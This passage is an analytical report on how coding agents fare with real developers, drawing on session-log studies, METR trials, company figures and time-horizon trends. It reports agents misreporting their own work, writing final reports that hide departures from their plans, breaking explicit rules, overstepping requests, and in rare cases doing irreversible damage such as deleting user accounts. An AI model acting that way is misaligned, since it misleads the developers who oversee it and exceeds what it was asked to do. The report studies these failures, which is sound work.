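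Pushback is also broader than agent error, since it includes changes of mind such as "on second thought, skip the tests". A small Qwen model did the labelling and matched human labels on 79% of a test sample, while two people agreed on 94%. If the model's errors were equally likely in both directions, the measured 46% for pushback without interruptions would mean a true rate of about 43%. If they all went in one direction, the true rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%.

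The success scores are rough too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, two human raters reached 0.50 with each other, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the full set, reached 0.60 with the human scores. Its scores do not seem too high, because the human raters gave 88 of 100 sampled sessions 50 or more, with an average of 78.3. The sessions missing from the data are a greater concern. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if developers had abandoned 20% of all sessions, and each counted as zero, the average would fall from 73.2 to 58.6. The 87.5% therefore means that the agent at least partly succeeded in most of the sessions in the data, usually with help.

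Developers often provide that help early. When Claude Code finishes a plan, it leaves planning mode with a specific tool call. This call accounts for 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last one before 14.7% of interruptions. Many users thus stop the agent after seeing its plan and before it changes any code.

### Why more code survived than in April

In the April version of SWE-chat, 44.3% of agent-written code reached a commit, compared with 59.4% in a later version. Baumann and colleagues do not name a cause for the rise, but they list several other changes in the data. The number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions with Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. If the April sessions kept their old average and every session counts equally, the sessions added since then must average about 67%.

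Vibe coding can explain part of the rise. It grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months, and users keep more of the agent's code when they work this way (65.0%, compared with 55.9% when people and agents code together). But at these rates, even going from no vibe coding to only vibe coding would raise the average by only 9 of the 15 points. The rest must come from users keeping more of the agent's code within each way of working, which could reflect better models, different projects and tools, or less careful users.

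The rates of pushback, interruption and clarification stayed fairly stable from January to September, so there is little sign in the logs that agents needed less correction. Baumann and colleagues warn that the high survival rate in vibe coding may reflect lower scrutiny instead of better code. Following the same developers over time would help distinguish these explanations, and 78% of the users contributed more than one session.

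### Seven kinds of breakdown

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied breakdowns between developers and coding agents. They counted a breakdown only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected in the conversation. Their data combined 5,785 sessions from the April version of SWE-chat with 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that exports chats, mostly from assistants built into code editors.

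GPT-5.4 read each whole session and listed the breakdowns with quotations. In a second pass, it discarded those that the quotations did not support, leaving 16,118 of the original 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be real. GPT-5.4 then labelled every breakdown by kind, cause, damage and outcome. Some breakdowns belong to more than one kind, so the shares for each kind add up to more than 100%.

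| Kind of breakdown | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit rule | 38.3% | Turning a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Adding endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
| Reporting its own work wrongly | 22.6% | Declaring all ten tasks complete when a database column was missing |
| Faulty code | 17.8% | Adding a test that expects the wrong year |
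| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.6% | Blaming old settings for errors in the source files |
| Doing more than asked | 10.2% | Changing a presentation's format when asked why a slide was landscape |
| Mistakes in running commands | 2.9% | Using a command format that the developer's system does not accept |

Underspecified instructions caused 15.4% of the breakdowns, including 44% of those in which the agent misread what the developer wanted. The most common cause, at 36.5%, was an agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. In SWE-INTERACT, agents also failed more often on requirements they had been told about than on ones nobody had mentioned. GPT-5.4 could not determine a cause for 26.9% of the breakdowns, and its cause labels matched the experts' in only 72% of a sample.

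The 15.4% probably understates how often missing information leads to wrong code, because some cases would not be counted. A developer who sees endless scrolling might write "add page buttons", which looks like a new request. Another might not notice the agent's wrong guess, or might fix the code by hand without telling the agent.

The strict definition also explains a large difference between the two studies. Tang and colleagues found about 0.05 breakdowns per user turn in command-line sessions, while Baumann and colleagues report pushback on 46% of prompts. More than two thirds of those command-line sessions come from SWE-chat, so most of the difference must come from how the studies count. Tang and colleagues group repeated objections to one fault into a single breakdown, and they exclude changes of mind and anything the quotations do not prove. The share of prompts that respond to a real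 mistake probably lies between the two figures.

### Why most breakdowns did no lasting damage

In 90.5% of the breakdowns, the only harm was extra effort and lost trust for the developer, who had to explain something again, wait for another attempt, or check a claim that turned out to be false. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, mostly to code, and only 11 cases (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, an agent's change to the settings of a cloud service destroyed existing user accounts.

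The method partly explains these low rates of damage. The data include only breakdowns that a developer noticed, usually soon after they happened, when they were still easy to undo. They exclude damage discovered after the session, and would also miss the server that reports success every night, because nobody objected to it.

Preventing damage also depended mostly on the developers. Only 9.3% of breakdowns have a resolution recorded in the logs. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3.0% it corrected itself. This protection weakens when people delegate more. Among breakdowns that caused damage, 7.8% of those in command-line sessions affected systems outside the project, compared with 1.6% of those in code editors.

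Damage severity was also the model's least accurate label. The model matched the experts in 64% of a sample, and the experts agreed with each other in 71%. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, the two models' labels differed mainly on whether a breakdown had caused reversible damage or only wasted effort. Damage that was hard to reverse stayed below 2% with both. The 90.5% figure is therefore uncertain, but serious damage was rare among the problems that developers caught.

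Breakdowns per user turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Some of this decline may come from the growing share of command-line sessions, which have fewer breakdowns per turn than editor sessions. Broken rules and wrong reports made up a growing share of breakdowns, both overall and within each type of session.

A developer who steps away from an agent depends on its final report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with the logged actions in the 5,851 sessions of the April SWE-chat data. The reports referred to about one action in eleven. This fraction understates what the reports covered, because the method matches each statement to at most one action, so "I read the configuration files" counts for only one file. A report that listed every command would also be useless. A more worrying finding is that the further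 an agent had departed from its original plan, the more closely its report resembled that plan.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many of the reports' claims were true, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. They dropped this measure after checking 99 claims by hand. The model had accepted 66 as supported by the log, but a human reader rejected 37 of those. AI judges came close to human raters on the overall success of a session but accepted far too many unsupported individual claims.

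### Trials with and without AI

The logs contain no comparison with developers doing the same work without an assistant. In 2025, METR made this comparison with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers described each task in advance, and METR randomly assigned it to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). These times include prompting, checking and repairs, so they measure effort that counts of pushback reflect only indirectly.

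METR (2026) then reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the trial alone does not prove a speed-up.

METR considers these estimates unreliable because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruiting harder. The study therefore lost many of the people and tasks that would benefit most from AI, so METR thinks the true speed-up is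 probably larger.

The time records were also flawed, because developers who use agents often work on something else while they wait, which makes the hours spent on one task hard to define. Some also said that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in the number of tests they wrote. The first trial remains good evidence about the tools of early 2025, but it is not a good estimate for current agents. The second shows that developers' opinions had changed a lot, but not how much their speed had changed.

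### Results from inside companies

Some AI companies measure how often agents complete tasks that their own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results varied greatly by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

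An average such as 46% therefore depends on which tasks a company hands over. A team that mostly writes demanding infrastructure code should expect a rate nearer 25% than 79%. The mix of tasks can also change over time. OpenAI reported in its September post in the same series that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work, so the rise from 23% to 46% may understate the improvement. However, these researchers are unusually well equipped. In the November figures, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which few developers elsewhere could afford.

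OpenAI sells these agents and chose how to measure their success, so its figures deserve less trust than an outside test. Still, the low result for inference code suggests that the company did not publish only flattering numbers. Outside checks also have limits. METR's researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The published text omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers therefore cannot check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

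*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes a test of AI models on tasks that the staff of Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch is a research group that tracks progress in AI and does not sell models. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to people. The best models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the points on average.

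In November, Hong (2026) reported on six newer or competing models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to stop at their first attempt and struggled to pick out the important findings.

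Epoch's test covers few tasks, all from one organisation, and most are not programming. It is still relevant to coding because two models with similar benchmark results scored 17 points apart, which shows how poorly benchmarks can predict performance on untidy work. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason for caution when using a model to judge an agent's output.

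### How quickly the figures age

METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half of the time. The best models had a time horizon of about one hour in March 2025, while METR's first trial was running. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. It estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold in a year. At that rate, they would have nearly quadrupled between the April version of SWE-chat and November.

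Forecasts go out of date just as fast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 prediction that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, made when the best model was at about five. Within weeks, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide partly because the model had solved nearly all the tasks in the old set. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks that determined the original estimates had taken people eight hours or less, so METR had to add longer ones.

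How fast AI time horizons are growing is better established than the length of any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the estimates of human times were consistently wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

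The time horizons in METR's November update cover tasks with answers that a program can check, so a longer horizon does not mean an equal gain in reliability on a developer's next request. Results in the same update were weaker on work that needs judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff did not find any of the evaluations that models had designed for them useful.

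Company data also suggest that agents are less reliable in everyday use than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on benchmarks. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are uncertain because the estimates came from a general index of benchmark results, not from METR's own measurements of each model, and because employees may give agents harder or vaguer tasks than benchmarks contain. Still, the method alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

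Developers in SWE-chat interrupted and corrected their agents about as often in September 2026 as in January, although time horizons should have grown almost fivefold over that period at METR's rate. The developers may have given better agents harder work, as OpenAI's researchers did. If so, the rate of correction could stay near one prompt in two for some time, even as agents finish much longer tasks.
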